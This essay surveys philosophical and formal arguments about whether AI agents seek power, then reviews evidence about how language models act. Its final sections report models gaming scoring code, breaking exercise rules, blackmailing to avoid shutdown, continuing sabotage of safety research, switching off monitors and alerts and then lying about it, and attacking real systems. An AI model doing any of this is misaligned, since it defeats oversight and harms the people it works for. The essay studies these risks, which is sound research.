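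Suppose a free tool would let an agent bring about whichever of two outcomes it prefers. Without the tool, it gets the outcome it aims for 60% of the time. An agent that cares only about the outcome always takes the tool. If we instead draw its desires at random from a bell curve, as Gallow does, it takes the tool only about 56% of the time, because it may dislike the worlds in which it uses the tool.

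Gallow includes the agent's own actions in the worlds because an AI that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to take time away from its calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms. Still, most goals people would give a machine are probably closer to being only about the outcome. A customer who wants milk, for example, hardly minds which road the machine takes. The more an agent cares about results and the less about how it gets them, the stronger the link between finding something useful and pursuing it.

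### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions whether the extreme levels of resources that worry Bostrom would be useful for almost any goal. Philosophers commonly hold that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it "promotes" one of its goals. For example, opening an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. Bostrom's argument assumes that acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal, which Sharadin argues is hard to defend once we define promotion.

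One natural view is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but we then have to say more likely than what. In one of Sharadin's examples, an academic called Artie has a 95% chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he publishes nothing. Because he will probably publish regularly, his chance before he decides is about 91%. If we compare each plan with that figure, publishing sporadically counts against his goal, although it is far better than publishing nothing. Sharadin's solution is to compare actions with one another. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if

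P(G | A) > P(G | B).

The conclusion of Bostrom's argument must then also be that an agent has a reason to do one thing rather than another. Sharadin compares it to the claim that a man called Brett, whatever his goals are, has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison. The claim sounds alarming if the poison is left out, but Brett is a threat only if he is likely to face that choice.

In the same way, acquiring extreme levels of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but agents will seldom have only those two options. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate levels would be dangerous, but Sharadin denies that this promotes almost any goal. For example, he is as likely to manage to buy a stick of gum right now with one dollar as with a million, and great wealth would defeat the goal of being middle-class.

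Even if extra resources nearly always help a little, as a defender of Bostrom could argue, an agent has reason to gather them only when the benefit outweighs the effort and delay. The agent with 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking its count, but this would make it only slightly more certain. A person who wants to buy gum right now would miss the chance by making a million dollars first.

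Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. On this view, counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but getting more computers does not, because computers are not part of that goal. This is a weaker objection to Bostrom, because by the same standard buying a train ticket would not promote the goal of reaching Paris, although we can predict that people who want to go there will buy tickets. Sharadin notes that supporters of this view usually combine it with a view about probability.

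Sharadin allows that extreme resources would be more useful than moderate ones for an open-ended goal, such as calculating the digits of π. But he argues that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended, and that having such resources is different from pursuing them, which is harder and can fail in worse ways.

His point about pursuit is right, but it may give little protection against an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. Suppose a modest plan has a 99% chance of yielding a million paperclips, and an extreme plan yields either a billion or none. The modest plan yields 990,000 on average, so the extreme plan is better if its chance of success is above about 0.1%. An agent that wanted only a million paperclips would choose the modest plan unless the extreme one had more than a 99% chance of success.

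### Whether great capability makes power cheap

Some people have answered Gallow that acquiring resources and technology will cost a superintelligence much less than it costs people. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about the superintelligence's desires. People who accept the orthogonality thesis should be wary of such assumptions.

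This is a good answer when the agent dislikes taking the extra step, as when the π-calculator is reluctant to interrupt its work. It is less convincing about delay and the risk of failure, which usually depend partly on capability. In the milk example, a more capable AI that could build the vehicle in one minute instead of an hour would build it, because the milk would arrive after 16 minutes instead of the 20 it would take without the new vehicle. But capability can also reduce the benefit. If the AI could already make the trip in five minutes, it might gain nothing from a better vehicle.

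Greater capability can also make far more power available. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, most expected-utility maximisers would have reason to seek near-absolute power unless they already expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a great deal by seeking it.

### Goals that nobody draws from a hat

Developers do not choose an AI's desires at random, and Gallow acknowledges that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want anything else. This weakens both his result and the argument he criticises, because training could make power-seeking rarer or more common than random desires would.

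Thorstad thinks the way a system acquires its values could make power-seeking much rarer. He gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady cross the street and −100 to robbing her. He argues that, given how he came to have these values, he could not easily have ended up with the opposite ones, so he is not just lucky to have them. Adding blackmail and murder multiplies the number of possible evil value systems, but it hardly makes him more likely to have one. Similarly, he argues, a superintelligence with some capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training data would not get its values by luck.

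Training could also make power-seeking more common. Companies want agents that get results, and few customers would pay for one that cared as much about its route as about the delivery. An agent that cares mainly about results is likely to take the free tool, while an agent with Gallow's random desires takes it only a little more than half the time. A company might also give its agent an open-ended goal, such as maximizing profit.

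In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that an AI could want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as states seek power without wiping out all their rivals. But fear of retaliation helps keep the peace between states, and people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI.

Cappelen and colleagues also stress that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of an AI's goals. They suggest strengthening the case for instrumental convergence by assuming more about the AI's surroundings. For example, if people constantly destroyed AI systems and replaced them with better ones, took the products of their labour, and frustrated most of their goals, a desire for survival would be more likely to lead to catastrophe. They divide the estimate of catastrophe into three probabilities: that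 the AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe occurs if both happen. With invented values of 50%, 40% and 30%, the product is 6%.

Gallow and Thorstad say the argument needs this kind of additional assumption. Thorstad reads Gallow as showing that we cannot predict power-seeking in any troubling sense without saying more about an agent's nature and motives. Cappelen and colleagues do say more, but their conclusion then depends on how people treat AI systems, which can't be inferred from the usefulness of power.

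### From slight misalignment to indifference

Carlsmith and others infer power-seeking from misalignment rather than from random desires. Thorstad reconstructs their argument with two premises. The first is that people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents. The second is that misaligned agents would probably pursue things like power far enough to disempower humanity if they succeeded. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit follows from these premises.

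Thorstad objects that the two premises are plausible only if "misaligned" means something different in each. An AI that slightly overvalues people's drinking green tea is misaligned, and he would not be surprised if people deployed systems with faults of that size. But such an AI has no evident reason to disempower anyone. The second premise is plausible only if the AI has one of two much more serious faults: "catastrophic underweighting", where it gives far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment, or "rapid swamping", where it values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of success would outweigh the harm of disempowering people.

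The usual evidence for misalignment is misspecified rewards, goals that generalise badly, and the difficulty of detecting either. Thorstad accepts that all three occur but says no known case comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, such as the agent that hoarded keys. He expects such errors to become narrower and less likely as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. He also cites language models' moral understanding, including GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research.

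His point about degree is strong, because an example of a misplaced goal does not show that the agent would sacrifice everything else to it. His appeal to moral understanding is weaker, since the smile counter also understood what people value.

A small error in a goal could also have large effects if the goal is open-ended. Suppose an AI would subtract a billion points for disempowering humanity but, because of a training fault, adds 0.1 points for each cup of green tea when it should add none. If the points keep adding up, it would accept a takeover that was certain to bring more than ten billion extra cups. If its total for tea is capped at a million points, no amount of tea would be enough. Rapid swamping can therefore result from a small error per cup, but only if the value keeps growing and the AI has a realistic way to achieve enough of it.

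Thorstad says that informal arguments of this kind have persuaded few sceptics, and that this is why a growing number of researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will seek power.

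## What the theorems about power-seeking prove

The best-known of these proofs comes from Alex Turner, who criticised both sides of the coffee-robot debate for not specifying an environment. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) modelled an environment mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and worked out how the best possible agent would usually behave in it when its goal is unknown. They presented the finished theorem at a machine-learning conference in 2021, and several other theorems build on it.

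### A robot, three rooms and a cupboard

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that acts one step at a time. It has five parts:

- a finite list of states the agent can be in;
- the actions it can take;
- the probability that each action leads to each next state, which depends only on the present state and not on how the agent got there;
- a reward for being in each state;
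- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ times as much as one now.

The agent's policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy earns a greater total of discounted reward.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor. It can roll into a cupboard, where it shuts off permanently, or into a lobby that leads to a kitchen, a library and a workshop. It can stay in any of these rooms for as long as it likes. If γ is close to 1, the robot's total reward depends far more on where it settles than on what it passes on the way. With γ at 0.99, for example, settling in a room that gives 1 point per step is worth 100 points in all, while the reward for a single step in the lobby is counted only once.

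Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure a state's power by how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the total discounted reward from an optimal policy. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step.

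If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the cupboard's power is 1/2, the average reward for being off. From the lobby the robot can choose the best of three rooms, so the lobby's power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such random numbers. Going to the lobby is therefore more power-seeking, in this sense, than going to the cupboard.

These figures depend on which reward functions we include in the average. If we knew that only the cupboard gave a reward, the cupboard would have the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on that choice.

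### What "most reward functions" means

Their solution is to start with any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. Suppose the rewards for the cupboard and the three rooms are 1, 2, 3 and 4 points per step, in some order. A very patient robot settles wherever the 4 is. The 4 is in the cupboard in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so shutdown is best for one reward assignment in four. With 999 rooms instead of three, it would be best for one in a thousand.

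The general proof pairs up assignments. If an assignment makes the cupboard best, swapping the cupboard's reward with the kitchen's makes the kitchen best. Every assignment that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours the kitchen, and the library and the workshop each provide another. This means shutdown cannot win a majority of the reassignments, which Turner and colleagues compare to voters. But their formal definition of "most" requires only that at least as many reassignments favour one side as the other, so a tie counts. A strict majority requires the agent to have some further option.

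The result has two main versions. One holds at every discount rate, but it requires the agent's options after one action to include a relabelled copy of all its options after the other, and few environments are that symmetrical. The other version covers a fully patient agent, which maximises its average reward in the long run. It is easier to apply because it depends only on the places or cycles where the agent could end up. Patience makes a large difference, since a robot that cared only about the next step would compare the cupboard with the lobby, and each would be better half the time.

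Turner and colleagues apply the patient version to the video game Pac-Man, with arbitrary rewards in place of the usual score. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen forever. A living player can still settle into thousands of other places or cycles, so staying alive is best under most reward functions. Gallow found a similar bias towards having more choices later.

More power in this sense is not always better for the agent. In another of their examples, one step leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The step towards greater power is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions, just as building a faster vehicle would have delayed getting the milk in Gallow's example.

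The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and that its policy is optimal, which is rarely true of trained systems in complicated settings. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power, but they conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

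Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't support this conjecture, which is the part that implies a danger to people. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to take over. But it gives no reason to think an AI would try, so it doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Gallow considers two ways to close the gap. An agent that wants to keep its options open might take every resource it can. But he points out that getting rid of people could also remove options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. And an agent may value its options without being willing to cause a catastrophe to keep them.

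Saying that the theorem shows agents seeking power can mislead, because an agent has power in Turner's sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. It could seek that kind of power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

Thorstad is right about what the theorem covers. Turner and colleagues themselves write that they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking policies would disempower other agents. The model of the robot contains no people, so the robot avoids the cupboard simply by going the other way.

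Still, if a machine can stay on only by overpowering the person who can switch it off, then avoiding shutdown means disempowering that person. The theorem does not cover whether a real machine would be in that position, which depends on its surroundings.

### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the result would be easy to reverse. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Once there, it can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

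Suppose the robot's cupboard offers twelve different dreams instead of shutdown, so that with the three rooms there are fifteen places to settle. If all fifteen rewards are different, the highest is on a dream in twelve cases out of fifteen. By the same method that had the robot avoid shutdown 75% of the time, it now settles in a dream 80% of the time.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept the result, designers can easily remove the danger by telling their AI systems about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see the dreams as much the same and value them about equally, they give up counting states, which was also their reason for thinking that the agent would avoid shutdown.

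A defender could accept the second half of the dilemma and count only differences that matter to the agent's goal, but this requires information about the goal, which the theorem was supposed not to need. Suppose the robot wants paperclips, every dream produces none, and the three rooms produce different numbers. The twelve dreams then count as one outcome, and the count is back to one against three. But once we know that the robot wants paperclips and that dreaming produces none, we can predict that it will stay out of Dreamland without counting anything.

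### Rewards the agent does not have

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on the rewards it would have if they were reassigned. In his example, an agent gives 3 points to being shut down and at most 2 to any other state, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with the 1 it gives to a state in one of the rooms would produce a different agent that goes to that room, but this has no influence on what the original agent does.

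Turner's count would help predict behaviour if training were equally likely to produce any of the reassignments. Thorstad doubts this for the same reason he doubts that he could easily have come to value robbing old ladies. The theorem does not model training, so it cannot settle the question. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be likelier than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

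This objection undermines the three-in-four figure, but the true figure could be higher or lower. It could be higher because a company would not keep a robot that preferred being off to doing its job.

If we know that a robot values only coffee, the theorem adds nothing to the earlier calculation, which used the robot's actual objective. A theorem about unknown goals would be more useful for a system like the agent that hoarded keys, whose designers did not know what goal training had given it. But to get a probability from the theorem, we would have to know how often training produces each goal.

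### Turner's own reservations

Turner came to doubt that the theorem applied to trained systems. In May 2023 he added a note to his forum post explaining the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" and thought it gave readers a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

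In the theorem, the reward function is the agent's goal, but a trained system may pursue something else, as the key-hoarding agent did. We could not have predicted that agent's behavior from a proof that the policy with the highest reward avoids shutdown. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about the goals an agent represents internally, which may differ from its reward.

The original paper defended its focus on optimal policies by noting that reinforcement-learning researchers try to bring trained policies closer to optimal. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their results cover a range of decision-makers, including some that choose partly at random and some that learn from experience.

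The robot shows why this is possible. Suppose it is clumsy, so it settles in its favourite of the four places only 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time. The cupboard is its favourite for a quarter of the reward assignments, so across all of them it ends up there

0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 25% of the time,

exactly as often as a perfect robot does. What matters is that the robot is "retargetable", meaning that we can send it somewhere else by changing its rewards. A robot that rolled into the cupboard whatever its rewards were would not be retargetable, and the result would not apply to it.

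The later theorem is therefore a good answer to the complaint that real systems are not optimal, but not to Thorstad's objection about reassignments, because it still involves counting them.

### Power as a set of lotteries

The philosopher Christian Tarsney also thinks there is some truth in the claim that most agents have reason to seek power, and he tried to state it more generally. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, an agent works its way through a decision tree. At some points it chooses a branch, at others chance does, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. His assumptions differ from Turner's as follows:

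| | The 2021 theorem | Tarsney's results |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A finite set of states, which the agent can fully observe | A finite decision tree with at least three possible outcomes |
| What the agent values | Rewards for states, discounted or averaged over time | Final outcomes, in any way at all |
| How it chooses | It follows an optimal policy | It maximises expected utility and is certain that it will keep doing so with the same goal |
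| How we treat an unknown goal | We count reassignments of the rewards | We draw the utility function at random |

The random draw must meet three conditions. It must treat all outcomes alike, so that any reassignment of the utilities among them is equally probable. It must not rule out any utility function in advance, and it must have no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not assume that the utilities are independent of each other. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, although he is sceptical of the arguments that every capable agent must.

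He calls a probability distribution over final outcomes a lottery. An agent is more powerful, roughly, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Power can then be a convergent instrumental goal in three strengths. Given a choice between two positions, a random agent might be:

- at least as likely to choose the more powerful one (weak convergence);
- more likely to choose it (strict convergence);
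- certain to choose it, in the sense of having a probability of 1 (absolute convergence).

Each of these has to hold however we draw the utility function, so long as the draw meets the three conditions.

The strength of the convergence depends on what "a wider range" means. In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that the other does, and some more. Suppose one café serves tea and coffee, and another serves tea, coffee and water. An agent that likes water best will choose the second café. An agent that prefers tea or coffee can get it at either, so it chooses at random. If each drink is equally likely to be its one favourite, the agent goes to the second café with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so the convergence is strict but not absolute.

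Absolute convergence requires a position that extends the agent's reach in every direction. Suppose a machine with three drinks dispenses the one an agent requests 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. A second machine dispenses the requested drink 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Every agent that is not indifferent between all three drinks prefers the second machine.

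Such an agent will also take a risk to use the better machine. If it values the drinks at 1, 0.5 and 0, the first machine is worth 0.7 to it and the second 0.85, so it would accept up to about a 17% chance of ending up with its least favourite drink for a chance to use the second.

Tarsney thinks these two cases partly vindicate some of the goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one over whatever happens without it. An agent that survives can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can get others too. Free information cannot reduce an agent's choices either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. The case for money, energy and computing power is weaker, since it assumes that they help with any goal.

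These comparisons are idealised, as he acknowledges. Most real choices mean giving up some possibilities to gain others, so one position rarely offers everything that another does.

### More options, but no more attractive

To compare more positions, Tarsney tries ignoring which outcomes an agent can bring about and considering only how much control it has over them. A position that lets an agent choose between a 90% chance of tea and a 90% chance of coffee then confers the same power as one that offers the same odds for coffee and water. Formally, we may relabel the outcomes of one position before checking whether the other position includes the relabeled one.

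This more flexible notion of power gives only weak convergence, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. An agent can go up and accept a fixed lottery, or go down and choose between two others. With drinks as the outcomes, the probabilities are:

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

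If we swap the labels "tea" and "coffee", the lottery for going up becomes the first lottery for going down. Going down therefore offers a relabelled copy of what going up offers, plus a second lottery, so it counts as more powerful. But the chance of water is the same in every lottery, so an agent goes up if it prefers tea and down if it prefers coffee. The second lottery doesn't change this, because it appeals only to agents that prefer coffee, and they would go down without it. Since each preference is equally likely, a random agent chooses the more powerful option only half the time.

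Tarsney gets strict convergence back by again requiring room in every direction. After relabelling, every lottery in the weaker position has to lie strictly inside the range of the stronger one. The four notions of power give these results:

| What the more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Everything the other does, and more | Strict |
| Everything the other does, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
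| A relabelled copy of everything the other does, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy of everything the other does, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

The last notion cannot give absolute convergence because the weaker position may happen to offer the outcomes that a particular agent likes best.

### Agents that are easy or hard to please

Even the most flexible of these notions leaves many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable, because no ranking that covers every pair can guarantee that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position.

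His proof compares a power to exclude an outcome with a power to promote one. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the "veto" position, the agent rules out one of them, and the other three are equally likely. In the "boost" position, it raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others has a probability of 1/6. An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. Their expected utilities are:

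| Position | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1 | 1/3 |
| Boost | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the veto because it can then exclude the only outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent prefers the boost. Tarsney's conditions allow either kind to make up nearly all the agents in a random draw, so we cannot say which position a randomly drawn agent will probably choose without knowing more about its goals.

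Turner's formula ranks all states by giving each one a number, but only after we have chosen which reward functions to average over, and a different choice can reverse the ranking. Tarsney concludes that any definition of power that ignores how a particular kind of agent gets its goals will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what those agents choose.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

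The predictions improve if an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be worth more to an expected-utility maximiser, because absolute power would let it choose its favourite outcome. Real agents could at most come close to absolute power, but expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities, so coming close is worth nearly as much.

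For example, suppose that an agent in the four-outcome case could gain near-absolute power, which would let it give any outcome a probability of 97%, with 1% for each of the others. This power is worth 0.97 to the agent that is hard to please. If its alternative is the boost position, worth 0.5, it would try for the power even with a 48% chance of failing and getting nothing. The same power is worth 0.99 to the agent that is easy to please. That is more than the 5/6 it gets from a boost but slightly less than the 1 it gets from a veto, so it has no reason to seek more power if it already has a veto.

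How much the results help predict an AI's behavior therefore depends on the world the AI enters. If it had a good chance of controlling almost everything, we could expect most random goals to make that attractive. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have many rivals, and pursuing power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. His results predict much less about an agent in that world.

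He does not estimate how likely a real AI would be to seek power, which would require assumptions about how it gets its goals and what it would have to give up to gain power. He adds that a 50% chance would be more than enough to worry about. But he does not claim that training produces random goals, and he leaves open whether AI systems will have values that make them harmless.

An AI might also dislike seeking power, regardless of the outcome. Tarsney's results leave out this possibility because they are about agents that care only about final outcomes. An agent with a strong enough aversion could turn down any amount of power, and no form of power would then be absolutely convergent. He suggests that weak and strict convergence might still hold, because if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to like power as to be averse to it. But developers can try to make aversion more likely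 through training.

Tarsney also does not show that an agent that seeks power would take it from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. Tarsney thinks one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of others' once agents want different things and will not give way, but he leaves it to others to prove when an agent would have reason to disempower the rest.

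## What language models do with narrow objectives

None of these theorems describes how training gives an agent its goals, so predictions about real systems must rely partly on observation. Language models now work for hours on tasks with a single measure of success. Researchers have recorded what the models do when the easiest way to succeed is one nobody wanted, and when they have no permitted way to succeed.

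### Asking a model and watching it work

Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o listed sensible research strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the work, and it refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. It also rejected his suggestion to collect keys without opening any chests.

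GPT-4o clearly inferred what the instruction had left unsaid. But the second question named the harmful plan and asked for an opinion on it, and the model had nothing to gain by approving. GPT-4o also called hoarding the keys counterproductive because the game gave points only for opened chests, so we can't infer from its answer what it would do with a bad plan that scores well.

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, found models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). One task asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program took the right answer from the scoring system and interfered with the timing, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered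 "no" each time.

METR also tried adding a sentence to the instructions for another task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, reproduces the results:

| Added to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to game the score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
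| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Ten percentage points here is a difference of only two runs, so none of the sentences clearly helped. METR cautions that o3 could probably tell the Alzheimer's story was made up.

These rates come from a task that was unusually prone to the problem. METR caught o3 gaming the score in only 0.7% of runs across its main set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30% or more, and on one of those tasks o3 did it in every run. The model could see the whole scoring program on the research tasks, which may have suggested the idea of cheating and made it easier. The research tasks may also have been harder. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more money by scoring well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated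 in the way the models did, though people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its cybersecurity exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, and rules limit what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model broke the rules or went outside the exercise in some runs without being prompted to cheat. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

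Unlike o3, these models described their behavior as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks that some may have misunderstood the rules. On some of METR's tasks, o3 also reliably thought that its shortcut was what the user wanted. Models that game a score therefore do not always recognize that the user would object, though o3's ten answers show that they sometimes do.

### Why answers and conduct come apart

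Training can produce this mismatch without anyone intending it. Suppose that developers reward a model in conversation for giving the right opinion about cheating, and reward it in programming for passing automatic tests, which a shortcut passes more often than honest work does. With invented scores:

| Behaviour | Conversation | Programming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns cheating and works honestly | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
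| Condemns cheating and cheats | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Defends cheating and cheats | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A hypocritical model, which pursues high scores in some settings and respects people's wishes in others, earns the most reward. It need not plan to deceive anyone, because each behaviour earned a reward in the setting where the model learned it. METR suspects something like this is happening, because its tests resemble the settings where models learn to get high scores more than those where they learn to respect people's wishes.

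An experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025 gives this account some support. As Rogero describes it, a model that learned to game its scores in training also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so anyone who tested the model only by talking to it would have missed the problem.

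A model may also judge a situation differently when it is in the middle of a task. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems during an exercise while insisting in its reasoning that they were simulated. The researchers showed other copies of the same model the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the rest of the task. These copies, which had no task that depended on the systems being simulated, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

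This affects Barnett's argument that designers can use a model's judgement of what is good. They may get a better judgement from a copy of the model that is not doing the work, but they must be careful about what they show it. Anthropic found that monitors that read the agent's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they believed, from that reasoning, that the systems were simulated.

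### Threats, stories and conflicting instructions

The models in METR's tasks had ordinary goals and did little harm. A model might do more harm if its goal were more important or under threat. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by putting models to work in simulated companies. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested. In one run it learned from company emails that it was about to be shut down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or its assigned goals conflicted. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

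Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, raised the main objection to this kind of evidence. He said that researchers can set up such scenarios to have a particular outcome, and that Anthropic has an incentive to make language models look dangerous. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) had asked him about a later simulation, in which Claude coached a person into leaking information without being told to. Shenk is right that we can't use the 96% figure to predict how models will behave in a real office, where an assistant will seldom learn both that it is being replaced and that its manager is having an affair. But a contrived scenario can still show what a model would do if it faced such a choice.

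Which of the two triggers caused the blackmail matters for the argument from a narrow objective. A model that blackmails someone because its replacement would abandon its assigned goal is behaving like the coffee robot. If it does so when no goal is at stake, it must have some other reason, and Anthropic has since suggested one. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. A model trained on such text might threaten the executive because the AI in a story would do so, without working out that survival would help it achieve anything.

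According to Gulf News, Anthropic says it has completely removed this behaviour from newer models. That fits fairly well with the explanation that the models were playing a role learned from stories, since such a role should be easier to train away than a conclusion a model could reach afresh from almost any goal. But it fits equally well with training that taught the models to recognise this kind of test. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic still found cases of models acting against a user's instructions, for example by altering records or hiding a code change. Their apparent motives included protecting another model, which has little to do with any objective the user had set.

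AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, a more serious kind of misconduct. None of them started sabotage unprompted. AISI also tested whether they would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Continuing the sabotage may reflect a willingness to go along with a situation more than a desire to create it.

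Ambiguous instructions also make the evidence harder to interpret, especially in tests where a model evades a shutdown. Suppose someone tells a model to finish ten problems and, after the seventh, warns it that the computer is about to shut down, without saying whether finishing or shutting down takes priority. If the model keeps the computer running, it may value its survival, or it may have taken the instruction to finish too seriously. Researchers can separate these possibilities by stating that shutdown takes priority. If the model then allows the shutdown, the ambiguity probably caused the earlier resistance, but if it still resists, ambiguity doesn't explain its behavior.

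In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which an agent applied an instruction too broadly. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that was told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat. Later, while repairing a testing system, it treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. A second agent, assigned to move a program to match an existing example, removed the program's safety monitor because the example had none. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. The second agent afterwards falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

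OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) also reports that the company had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off, and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

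Some models act with more restraint when they have clearer information. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it assumed was part of its exercise. When the researchers reran the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

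### Tasks with no permitted way to finish

The worst behaviour so far has come from models with ordinary instructions, often on tasks that they could not finish by permitted means. In Anthropic's incidents, four models were asked to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret data, in seven runs that each took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The models were told that they had no internet access, but because of a mistake in the set-up they did. They were not told which systems were off limits, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, as is normal for such tests. These models kept at their task, unlike the ones that Everitt and colleagues tested, which did not measure blocks often enough to build a good tower.

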